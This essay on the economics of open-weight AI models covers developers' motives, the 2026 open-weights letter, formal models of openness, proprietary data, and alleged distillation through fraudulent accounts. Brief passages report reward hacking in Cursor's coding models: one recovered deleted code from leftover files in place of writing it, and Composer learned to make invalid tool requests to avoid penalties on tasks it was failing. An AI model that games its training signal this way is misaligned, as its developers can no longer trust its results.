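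Azoulay and colleagues' most hopeful scenario centres on a "rogue" giant, possibly Meta, that might publish its models to help its other products, improve its reputation or attract researchers. Start-ups and universities could then experiment cheaply, much as Android let many manufacturers make smartphones and put some pressure on Apple's prices.

They saw two weaknesses in this scenario. A free model lowers the profit anyone else can expect from building a competing one, so a giant that publishes its models could push newcomers further towards applications. The giant could also become less open later, as Google did when it tightened its control over parts of Android.

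Meta moved away from releasing open weights, then partly returned to it. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced, and the company later kept its newest models closed. On 15 October 2026 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model for programming and other multi-step work. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that the weights are also available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

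When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it had just launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta gave away its leading model in the Llama years, as one would expect of a company that makes its money elsewhere, but giving away its second-best model looks more like open core. Competition may not be the only reason, since holding back the strongest model also limits misuse. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it, according to Chen.

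But the supply of open models did not depend on Meta. Open models kept improving while Meta was holding back, largely because of Chinese companies, some of them much smaller than the tech giants.

### What the other developers are selling

*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Christopher Foster, 2025) groups the motives for publishing under "strategic market openness", which covers any case where a developer opens something valuable because that serves its wider goals.

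A developer can publish a small or old model as a kind of free trial, and people who start with it may later pay for the better one. In Foster's comparison of releases up to August 2025, the open models from OpenAI and Google were lightweight versions and xAI's was an old one. The licence for OpenAI's gpt-oss models puts few restrictions on use, so OpenAI protects its main business by limiting which models it releases.

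A developer can also publish to set a standard, which gives it reason to release something close to its best. Google did this a decade ago with TensorFlow, free software for building AI systems. TensorFlow worked especially well with the chips in Google's cloud, so people who learned to use it were more likely to become customers for those chips.

Foster thinks both these motives and openness itself will last. The prediction is plausible for the industry as a whole, but Meta's changes of course show that it does not hold for every company. The concept also covers national and academic goals as well as commercial ones, so almost any release would fit it. It becomes more useful when one asks what a particular developer sells and whether its releases match.

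Nvidia sells the chips that most AI models run on, and its open-weight Nemotron models give people another reason to buy them. It has also published the training data and recipes for some of these models, which a company that made its money selling models would be reluctant to do. In March 2026 Nvidia announced plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Taboga reports that Nvidia took in $82 billion in the quarter to April 2026, more than three times that amount, so even a small increase in chip sales could pay for the plan.

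The Chinese developers differ a great deal. Alibaba and Tencent have clouds and large customer bases, and Xiaomi makes phones and other devices, so they can earn money from AI without charging for a model. DeepSeek is affiliated with a hedge fund. Moonshot depends much more on its models, which other companies can host. Moonshot's position is closer to MongoDB's than to Google's, and its licence is also similar to MongoDB's, since it requires large hosting companies to make a separate deal.

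Moonshot's reasons for publishing its weights are less obvious. One may be trust, since a foreign company that would not send its data to a Chinese provider can run the weights on its own machines. US trade restrictions may be another, as Foster suggests for DeepSeek and Alibaba, because openness helps Chinese companies compete when they have limited access to chips.

Firms may also publish weights to attract investors. After releasing K3, Moonshot was reportedly seeking to go public at a valuation of about $30 billion, though its annualized revenue in June was only $300 million. If publishing the weights helped attract investment at that valuation, the gain could easily have exceeded the lost fees. But investors can lose interest, so this is a less dependable reason to publish than Nvidia's chip sales.

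### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, shortly after K3 appeared, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models too early. In NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and let customers avoid depending on a single provider. They admit that a developer loses control of a model after releasing it, but say that outside researchers can find and fix more of its faults.

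The signatories' businesses seemed to explain their position. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware, Microsoft and IBM sell cloud services, and the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that could not afford to train a large model. Shepard (2026) noted in *Fortune* that wider use of AI would raise Nvidia's chip sales. The companies also asked the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, which would help Nvidia too.

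James (2026) reports in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. This is true only if reselling doesn't count, because Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud and owns a large share of OpenAI. 吕 interprets Microsoft's signature as a hedge against depending on one closed supplier.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed the letter on its first day. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, described them as the closed-model leaders with the most to gain from a crackdown. About a day later, TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported OpenAI's signature on 25 July. Google had signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's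 published list had more than 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX, the owner of xAI.

So a company's business does not reliably predict whether it signed. But signing committed nobody to publish anything, so OpenAI and Google could support open models in general while keeping their best ones closed. Elastic and Redis also signed, although both had restricted their own software when cloud companies profited from it. Releases are better evidence of motive because they require a company to give something up.

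The original signatories' interests weaken the idea that open releases matter little, though they do not make the signatories' arguments wrong. Companies that own chips, clouds and applications lobbied for the supply of free models, and they would have had much less reason to do so if publishing weights had no real effect on who earns what.

In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) was surprised that the letter also defends distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The letter's signatories distinguish this from unlawful copying of closed models, but the defence still benefits companies that want to catch up more than those in the lead.

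Anthropic did not sign and published its own position three days later. It opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants governments to stop large-scale distillation, keep powerful chips from authoritarian states and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Limits on distillation would help a company that sells closed models. But Anthropic's safety case depends on what people could do with a capable model after downloading it, which can't be judged from the company's commercial interests.

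## Economic models of how open a developer chooses to be

Economists have built formal models of when openness is profitable for a developer and who else gains from it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) treats openness as a matter of degree, from a well-documented API to downloadable weights. In its model, a developer may become less open when its customers are slightly reluctant to leave, and more open again when they are very reluctant to leave.

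### An incumbent, a deployer and a rival

An incumbent developer sells access to its AI model through its own hosted service. A deployer, for example a company that makes a programming assistant, adapts the model, pays the developer a fee for each unit of use and earns revenue from the finished product. The events run in this order:

1. The incumbent chooses a high or low fee and how open to be.
2. The deployer decides how much to spend on adapting the model, and people use the product.
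3. A rival developer arrives with an equally capable model and a low fee, and both developers announce their terms.
4. The deployer picks one of the two models and adapts it, and people use the new version of the product.

In the first period, adaptation costs the deployer

cQ₁² / (1 + η₁)

where Q₁ is the quality of the product, c sets how expensive adaptation is, and η₁ (eta) is the incumbent's openness. Doubling the quality costs four times as much. Raising η₁ from 0 to 1 halves the cost of any given quality.

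In the second period, the cost depends on which model the deployer picks:

- Staying with the incumbent: cQ₂² / [(1 + kα₁)(1 + η₂)]
- Switching to the rival: cQ₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η̃₂)]

Here η₂ and η̃₂ are the two developers' openness in the second period, and α₁ is how much people used the product in the first, which works out to Q₁. The parameter k measures how far the deployer's experience with the incumbent's model lowers the cost of adapting it again. Xu and colleagues call this effect a data flywheel. The deployer learns how the incumbent's model behaves and where it fails, which makes switching to another model costly. Unlike in the usual data feedback loop, use does not improve the model itself.

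The incumbent's earlier openness, η₁, lowers the cost of switching because published code and tools also help people adapt the rival's model. For example, DeepSeek built one version of its R1 model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the same fine-tuning software supports both.

In the second period, both developers open fully, because there is no later period in which openness could hurt them, and both charge the low fee. The deployer stays with the incumbent if kQ₁ ≥ η₁, meaning that its own experience is worth at least as much as the published material.

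### Why openness can fall and then rise

In one of the paper's examples, each unit of use earns the deployer 5, c is 1, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can go up to 1.5. The incumbent has three strategies worth considering:

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, open fully and let the deployer leave.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee, but open only as far as possible without losing the deployer.
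- **Dominate:** charge the low fee. This leads to more use and more experience, so the incumbent can open further and still keep the deployer.

Suppose k is 0.2. The deployer looks only at its profit in the current period, so at the high fee it chooses a quality of 1.25 × (1 + η₁). It will stay only if 0.2 × 1.25 × (1 + η₁) is at least η₁, which limits openness to one third. Quality is then 1.67 in the first period and 7.5 in the second, so Defend earns the incumbent 2.5 × 1.67 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 7.92. Harvest would earn 2.5 × 3.125 = 7.81. The same calculation for a weaker and a stronger k gives these profits, with the best in bold:

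| k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.81** | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | **7.92** | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.26 | 7.81 | 8.80 | **9.49** | 1.41 |

When k is 0.10, keeping the deployer would require so much secrecy that the incumbent prefers immediate profit. At 0.20, the deployer is worth keeping, and the incumbent becomes less open in order to keep it. At 0.26, experience gives the deployer such a strong reason to stay that the incumbent can be almost fully open.

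The last case fits step 4 of the argument, since the incumbent gives nearly everything away and keeps its customer. In the first case, it gives everything away and loses the customer to a rival. So whether openness shifts power depends heavily on k, which Xu and colleagues do not estimate.

### Required openness, mergers and subsidies

If a government requires full openness, an incumbent that would have chosen Harvest does nothing differently, but one that would have chosen Defend has to open up. This makes adaptation cheaper and raises total welfare (all companies' profits plus users' gains).

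Full openness causes trouble in Dominate, where the incumbent was charging a low fee to keep the deployer. The incumbent will now lose the deployer anyway, so it raises the fee. When k is 0.26, first-period quality falls from 5.4 to 3.1. The rival gains 7.0, while the deployer loses 7.1, users lose 2.8 and the incumbent loses 1.7. Total welfare falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

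The trap depends on narrow assumptions. In this example it exists only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the paper covers. With k at 0.25, the same requirement raises welfare by about 6%. The basic version also assumes none of the deployer's experience helps with the rival's model. If experience lowers the cost of adapting the rival's model even 2% as strongly as it does for the incumbent's, the trap disappears. Companies that switch models can usually keep their test questions and records of what users wanted, so some carry-over seems very likely. If the rival has to pay to enter the market, the incumbent may stay just closed enough to keep it out, and requiring the incumbent to open up can then do good by letting the rival in.

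A more basic problem with applying the trap to open weights is that the incumbent must open fully and still charge a high fee. Xu and colleagues leave out other hosts, as well as deployers that run the model themselves. If anyone can host the weights, a deployer that dislikes the higher fee can take the same model elsewhere, as in premise 1 of the argument. The result therefore fits a rule about publishing documentation and tools better than one about publishing weights. It could also fit weights under a licence like Kimi K3's, which lets the developer bargain with large hosts.

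A merger between the incumbent and the deployer removes the fee between them, which encourages adaptation, but Xu and colleagues assume that the merged company can use only its own model. If k is small, the rival's model would have been cheaper to adapt, and the merger can leave everyone worse off. In the running example, the companies gain from merging once k passes about 0.12, but users gain only above about 0.17, so between those values the companies would want a merger that hurts their users. The harm is smaller if the merged company can use the rival's model for some of its work.

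A subsidy for each unit of the deployer's use can also backfire. Suppose the low fee is 0.8, k is 0.185 and the government pays 0.5 per unit. Without the subsidy, the incumbent would choose Dominate and charge 0.8. The subsidy increases use, which makes the high fee more tempting, so the incumbent switches to Defend and charges 2.5. The deployer then pays 2.0 even after the subsidy, leaving both it and its users worse off. The incumbent gains 2.1, less than half of the 5.1 the government spends.

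This reversal also happens only in a narrow range of k, from about 0.180 to 0.187. When k is around 0.05 to 0.066, a subsidy of the same size moves the incumbent from Defend to Harvest. Both developers, the deployer and users then gain, though perhaps by less than the subsidy costs.

### A legal threshold for openness

Xu and colleagues assume that the incumbent obeys the openness rule. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) ask when a developer would rather pay the penalty than comply. In their analysis, a regulator decides how open a model must be, on a scale from 0 to 1, to count as open source. A developer whose model falls below that threshold faces extra legal costs, as it can under the EU's AI Act.

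A generalist has already built a model, and a specialist will fine-tune it for one field. They first agree on how to share the revenue. The generalist then chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. Fine-tuning becomes impossibly expensive as openness approaches zero. A more open model costs the generalist more to document and release, but less to host.

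With simpler symbols than the paper's, the generalist complies if the penalty is larger than

T × [A + (s − r − h) × B]

where T is the threshold, A is the model's performance before fine-tuning and B its performance afterwards. The generalist's agreed share of the revenue is s, its gain in reputation from openness is r, and h is the hosting cost it avoids, with r and h measured per unit of performance. Other things equal, a stricter threshold or a better starting model calls for a larger penalty.

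If the penalty is too small, the generalist pays it and keeps the model closed, and both companies lose money. If the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the generalist withdraws the model. Between these extremes, the result depends on how good the model was to begin with. If it was weak, the specialist's improvements can raise revenue enough for both companies to gain. If it was strong, the specialist gains but the generalist loses money.

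Openness rules can help the company that adapts a strong model in Qiu and colleagues' paper, whereas the openness trap in Xu and colleagues' paper hurts it. The papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about payment. Qiu and colleagues assume that a more open generalist automatically gives up part of its share of the revenue, while Xu and colleagues allow the incumbent to open fully and raise its fee. To predict the effect of a real release, one needs to know whether the developer can still charge for the model afterwards, which depends on the licence and on how many other companies can host it.

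### When the developer is ahead

Xu and colleagues also assume that the two developers' models are equally capable. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, instead studies a company whose model is better than the best free one. The company can release the model and have everyone who uses it help improve it, or keep it closed and sell access but improve it alone. It releases the model unless its lead exceeds a certain size.

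The choice also depends on how many of the company's other products could use the model. A company with few such products would rather sell access. A company with a moderate number gains a lot from outside improvements, while one that owns most of the possible products can make nearly all the improvements itself. Companies in the middle are therefore the most likely to release a model, although Habibi thinks that even the technology giants belong in this group, because language models have so many uses.

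The closed developer in Habibi's account also keeps its price below the level that would bring in the most money now, because customers who left for the free model would help improve it. Xu and colleagues link a low fee to greater openness, but in Habibi's account it helps a closed developer hold back an open model.

Habibi compared 86 AI models and found that developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model if it scored ten points above the best open model on a 100-point knowledge test. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely than other for-profit developers to release a given model. Both findings fit the theory, but they are correlations, and worry about misuse could also explain the first.

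In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, using data up to October 2025. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its costs. In their account, the rest of the return comes later, because the developer learns from what outsiders build and makes a better next model. In Xu and colleagues' economic model, outside work never improves the incumbent's AI model.

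The evidence for this learning is thin. Having 100 more outside developers was associated with a 0.05 rise in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the estimate rests on only 62 pairs of models and is barely distinguishable from zero. Jamison and Yu also chose their figures for the cost of openness to make the theory match what the companies did, so the "less than half" result does not directly measure anyone's costs.

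Their data suggest that openness attracts fewer extra users as models improve. The gain disappears at a quality score of about 0.43, while the best model in the sample scored 0.575. Their proposed explanation is that the best models are too big for many people to run on their own machines, which would support premise 2.

### How well the assumptions fit

Most of these papers reduce openness to a single number, an approach that Nobel and colleagues reject. Jamison and Yu average six scores, for weights, licence, data, architecture, fine-tuning and inference. A model with a restrictive licence and published data can therefore score the same as one with a permissive licence and secret data, although only the permissive licence may let competitors sell the model. Xu and colleagues combine access to weights with documentation, tools and licence terms, and acknowledge that separating these would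 bring their theory closer to real disclosure rules. Unlike releasing weights, improving an API's documentation does not allow another company to supply the model.

Three of the papers rightly treat a release as permanent, but a developer can still withhold its next model, as Meta did. Habibi's theory rules this out because a model in it stays open as it improves. Xu and colleagues let each developer open fully in the second period because no period follows it. A real developer expects to compete again, so it has a reason not to open fully.

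None of the four papers includes a government that wants its country's models to spread. This omission matters most for Jamison and Yu, because two of their five developers are Chinese. They attribute releases that are not immediately profitable to future profits, but state support or trade restrictions could explain some of them. In Qiu and colleagues' formula, r could include a political reward, and a developer with a large enough reward would open its model without any penalty.

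### Predictions that data could refute

Xu and colleagues suggest a direct test of their theory. Researchers would randomly assign programming teams different amounts of experience with one AI model, then measure what it costs them to adapt that model and a rival's to the same standard. If the experience helped about equally with both, it would not give teams a reason to stay with the first model, and the incumbent would have no reason to choose Dominate. Market data would be less useful because a better model or effective marketing can also keep customers with a developer.

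Qiu and colleagues predict that developers that comply with an openness threshold will often do just enough to meet it. If a legal definition of open source took effect and releases did not cluster around it, that would count against their account, as would a long period in which the best models were also the most open.

Moonshot is already a difficult case for Habibi's theory. It has few products compared with the technology giants, so the theory suggests that it should sell access and keep its weights private. Yet it released the weights of Kimi K3, and Xu and colleagues report that an independent evaluation placed the model close to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Investor attention, which the theory leaves out, might explain the exception. If many small developers kept releasing models well ahead of other open ones, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

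Jamison and Yu's theory implies that a developer with more outsiders building on its models should improve faster than a similar one with fewer. A fair test must account for spending on computing, since a rich developer may both attract more outsiders and train better models. Jamison and Yu adjust their estimate for the size of the next model but not for the amount of computing used to train it.

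## Is proprietary data the scarce asset?

People who think open releases matter little usually point first to the data that downloaders don't get. But "proprietary data" covers very different things. A hospital's patient records and a chatbot company's record of which answers people liked have different owners, affect a model differently, and are not equally hard to replace.

### Four kinds of data

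A model learns language and general knowledge from text, some of it private or available only under licence. Customer records are the files a business builds up through its work. Usage logs record what people asked a product to do and how they reacted to the result. Practice tasks are problems made for reinforcement learning, each with a way to check the answer, such as a broken program with tests that pass once it is fixed.

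| | Who holds it | Can a rival buy or make it? | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed or private text | Publishers, data sellers, social platforms | Mostly, with enough money | News within days, general knowledge over years |
| Customer records | Each business has its own | Rarely, but others in the same trade have similar records | Slowly, if the work changes little |
| Usage logs | Whoever runs the product | Mainly by winning users | Quickly, because they show reactions to an older model |
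| Practice tasks | AI developers and their contractors | Yes, with skilled staff and computing | Once models can solve them |

Text is probably the easiest proprietary data to replace. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that developers can get training data from open sources or buy it, so access to data does not currently keep newcomers out. That could change if courts make copyrighted text expensive, as Azoulay and colleagues warned.

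Usage logs are harder to get. Taboga points out that every provider collects customers' conversations and corrections as a by-product of running its service. OpenAI has the largest base of consumer subscribers, while Anthropic has extensive data from businesses. An acquisition recently gave xAI data on how programmers use the coding tool Cursor. So a rich company can buy usage logs, though it may have to buy the whole business that collects them.

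A developer can make practice tasks out of ordinary material. Cursor takes working software that comes with thorough tests, deletes a feature and trains its model to rebuild it, but the model has sometimes recovered the deleted code from leftover files instead of writing it. Once a model solves nearly all of the tasks, it has little left to learn from them, so the developer has to keep making harder ones.

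Customer records are scarce in a different way, because nobody else can get a law firm's files, but every other law firm has its own. Such records therefore support premise 2 of the argument, that a useful service needs more than weights, much better than they support premise 3, that few firms hold what such a service needs.

An open-weight model can even strengthen the position of those who own proprietary records, because they can run it on their own machines without sending files to an AI developer. In SiliconANGLE's *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (2026), Vipul Ved Prakash, who runs Together AI, describes "almost a stampede" towards open models that customers adapt to their own data. His company sells that service, so he has a commercial interest in describing the market this way. Still, customers have a real incentive to use open models, which also give them an alternative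 when they negotiate with a closed provider.

### When a data feedback loop protects the leader

Usage logs could matter more than the other kinds of data because they can improve the product, which attracts more users, who supply more logs. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) studied how two companies compete when both improve their products this way.

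A product can learn across users or within a single user. Google Maps learns across users, since each driver's phone improves the traffic predictions for everyone. A smart thermostat mostly learns the habits of one household. Learning across users helps a market leader win new customers. Learning within a user doesn't attract new customers, but it gives existing ones a reason to stay, because a new supplier would have to learn their habits from scratch.

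A newcomer can overcome a leader's head start in data by losing money on its early customers in order to learn from them. Suppose the leader's product is worth $80 to each user and more use would not improve it. The newcomer's product is worth $60 at first but would be worth $85 after a year of use. If the two have equal running costs, the newcomer must give up $20 per user in the first year to match the leader's offer, and can then earn $5 per user in every later year. This is worthwhile if investors value a dollar a year from now at 80 cents or more today. The newcomer also needs investors who will fund the first year, which Hagiu and Wright assume it has.

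So the leader's head start in data matters less than how much each company could eventually do with data. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright set out when the loop gives strong protection. The data must add a lot of value, keep adding it at high volumes, stay relevant, have few substitutes, and lead to improvements that rivals cannot easily see and copy.

Data can stay valuable for a long time when a product must handle rare cases. A system that warns drivers of collisions may reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of driving data, but drivers couldn't rely on it for their safety. The last few percentage points need far more data and are worth far more. The same may be true of an AI agent that works unsupervised for hours, since one unusual mistake can ruin the job.

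A company can also have a very large collection of data that doesn't suit its purpose. Hagiu and Wright give the example of x.ai, a start-up unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI, which built an AI assistant that arranged meetings by email. Its founder said that Google, despite all the data from its calendar and email services, had no relevant data, because none of those emails showed how people answer an AI that is negotiating with them.

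### Diminishing returns in search and forecasting

Search engines offer the best measurements of what usage data are worth, because they have learned from clicks for decades. *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries using between 0.1% and 100% of its data on past searches. People who did not know which search engine had produced the results then rated a sample.

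Cliqz's results for popular queries were about as good as Google's. Extra data made almost no difference to those results but helped substantially with rare queries. Because rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, a small search engine had a serious disadvantage even if it handled common searches well.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller benefit for Microsoft's Bing. Using Bing's internal records, they estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of searches in which people click on a result from 23.5% to 24.8%. They describe this estimate as more speculative than their other results. In their data the gain is logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds about the same amount, and the millionth search adds far less than the thousandth. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile, because Bing already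 had much more data than Cliqz.

Better data might not have won Bing many users. In an experiment, Allcott and colleagues also reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants. The participants noticed the drop in quality, but Bing's market share fell by only about 3 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Bajari and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in Amazon's sales forecasts. A longer sales history improved the forecasts for a product, though each additional period helped less. Adding more products to the data mostly did not help. Amazon's size therefore gave it less of an advantage than its total amount of data would suggest.

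These results may not carry over to language models. A search engine learns mostly about the query someone typed and similar ones, while a language model can apply what it learns from one conversation to very different ones. So a developer might need fewer logs, or each log might be worth more.

### Whether usage logs improve language models

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of such a loop. It describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started with its open-weight Llama 3.1. After each public release, it selected conversations from the new traffic, asked trained annotators to compare possible replies, and used their choices to train the next version. In week-long tests on randomly chosen users, seven of the eight publicly deployed versions increased engagement. The largest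 gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth.

Nie and colleagues found users' own reactions noisy, so the annotators' preferences provided most of the reward. The only reactions Meta ended up using to select training examples were whether people continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up. The real conversations were valuable mainly as a supply of realistic prompts, which a rival could partly imitate by paying people to chat. The tests measured the whole process, so they do not show how much the user data added. A character that keeps people chatting is also not necessarily better for them.

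*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor learns from reactions more directly, by turning programmers' responses into rewards for Composer, its coding model. The company can release an improved version every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but a company that can repeat the process several times a day may accumulate many of them.

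Cursor had earlier used a similar method on Tab, which suggests code as people type. Cursor reported that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people otherwise worked as before, they accepted about as many suggestions in total, with fewer interruptions.

The method works best with reactions to the current version of the model. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing some behaviours too far. Old logs therefore protect a company less than a steady flow of users does, and a leading company that loses its users may soon lose its data advantage too.

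Live feedback can also train a model to behave badly. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make such requests when it was likely to fail a task, because the discarded examples carried no penalty. A company with access to users also needs engineers who can find and fix problems like this.

Academic results are mixed on how much user feedback helps models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of users' feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, suspect that flawed tests hid some of the benefit. They asked two models to revise unsatisfactory answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint.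 With the complaint, the larger model fixed 89% of the problems and the smaller one fixed 53%. Without it, they fixed 70% and 26%. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge often preferred the other revision.

These figures are approximate, because the automated check on whether a problem had gone away agreed only weakly with human reviewers on real conversations. The experiment also tested only single revisions, and a complaint that helps a model fix one answer may not improve the model in general. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter classified only 48% of the complaints as useful for everyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest reflected personal preferences, such as wanting a vegan recipe. Such feedback helps a company keep existing customers but gives it little advantage with new ones.

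Outsiders can also learn from other people's conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's original answer with what it would have written had it already seen the user's next message. Training on the difference made models better at following instructions. The conversations came from WildChat, a public dataset. Such a dataset is less useful than a large company's daily traffic, but it gives newcomers some data to start with.

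### BloombergGPT and a newer case

Bloomberg, the financial data company, is a good test of whether private text is a strong advantage. In 2023 it announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that Shijie Wu and colleagues trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. On financial tasks, the model clearly beat open models of similar size and some larger ones.

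Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of OpenAI's general models. One test, ConvFinQA, asks a series of questions about companies' financial reports, many of which need arithmetic. GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT still did better at picking out names of people, places and organisations in financial documents.

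The comparison between BloombergGPT and GPT-4 is weak evidence that private data are worth little, though people still cite it for that even though both models are long out of date. GPT-4 was much bigger, with over a trillion parameters by an estimate that Azoulay and colleagues cite, so the two differed in far more than their data. BloombergGPT beat models of its own size, which suggests that the financial text did help, but less than GPT-4's greater scale and better training.

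The financial text was also less private than it sounds, since about 298 billion of the 363 billion tokens came from web pages and only about 5 billion from material Bloomberg had written itself. The case mostly shows that a large collection of specialised text could not make up for a weaker model. It provides little evidence about Bloomberg's customer records or usage logs.

Cursor's Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is a better result for a specialised company. Cursor started from an open model, according to Chowdhry (2026) in *Cursor*, so it did not have to pay for the basic training as Bloomberg did. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that, in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on programming tasks when those models ran at lower reasoning settings. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with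 $4.14 for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting.

It is unclear how much of this came from proprietary data, because Cursor also used far more synthetic training tasks than for the previous version, and a rival could make similar ones. But the contrast with Bloomberg suggests that training and feedback on the actual job are now worth more than a private collection of documents, and that specialised data are more useful when someone else has already published a strong general model.

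Moonshot is evidence against proprietary data being the scarce asset. It has no search index or social network, yet its Kimi K3 model came close to the best closed models. Developers may not need much proprietary data, or Moonshot may have gotten some of the benefit of other companies' data by copying their models.

### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

A developer can spend years collecting feedback and making practice tasks, but all its customers can see the resulting model's answers. Through distillation, a rival can train its own model on those answers and get part of what the original learned without seeing the data.

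Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Doing it to a competitor usually breaks the terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
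| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning, use of tools, programming, computer use |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some of Moonshot's account data matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that relies on copying has to keep collecting answers from new models, because the answers it already has come from an older one.

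Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the accusations added to a years-old debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3, and that no court or other independent body has ruled on the claims. Anthropic also stands to gain from limits on distillation.

By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges, about nine times the total Anthropic had reported in February. Some companies had quietly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, and some had bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers, so usage logs were leaking as well as what models had learned from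 them.

The US government supported the accusations the same month. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and said it made training a leading model much faster and cheaper. China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

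None of this shows how much the copying helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. A count of exchanges indicates how hard a company tried, but measuring what it gained would require training the same model with and without the copied answers. No accused company has published such a comparison.

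### Why copying may work badly on long tasks

Taboga gives a reason to think distillation transfers less than the accusations suggest. A student model learns from examples of what its teacher did, and those mostly show situations that a skilled model gets into. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it may be in a situation the examples never covered. It has not learned how to recover, so one mistake can lead to another.

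Suppose the student has an independent 1% chance at each step of departing from what the teacher would have done. The probability of at least one departure is under 10% over 10 steps, but about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) over 100 steps. A copied model could therefore do very well on short test questions and much worse on a long programming job.

But a departure can be harmless, because there are often several good ways to do a job. The student may also correct its mistake, for instance after a program fails its tests. If nine out of ten departures are harmless or the student corrects them, the chance of a serious mistake is only 0.1% per step, and about 90% of the 100-step tasks still succeed. Departures may also cluster in a few difficult tasks, which would leave more of the others without any.

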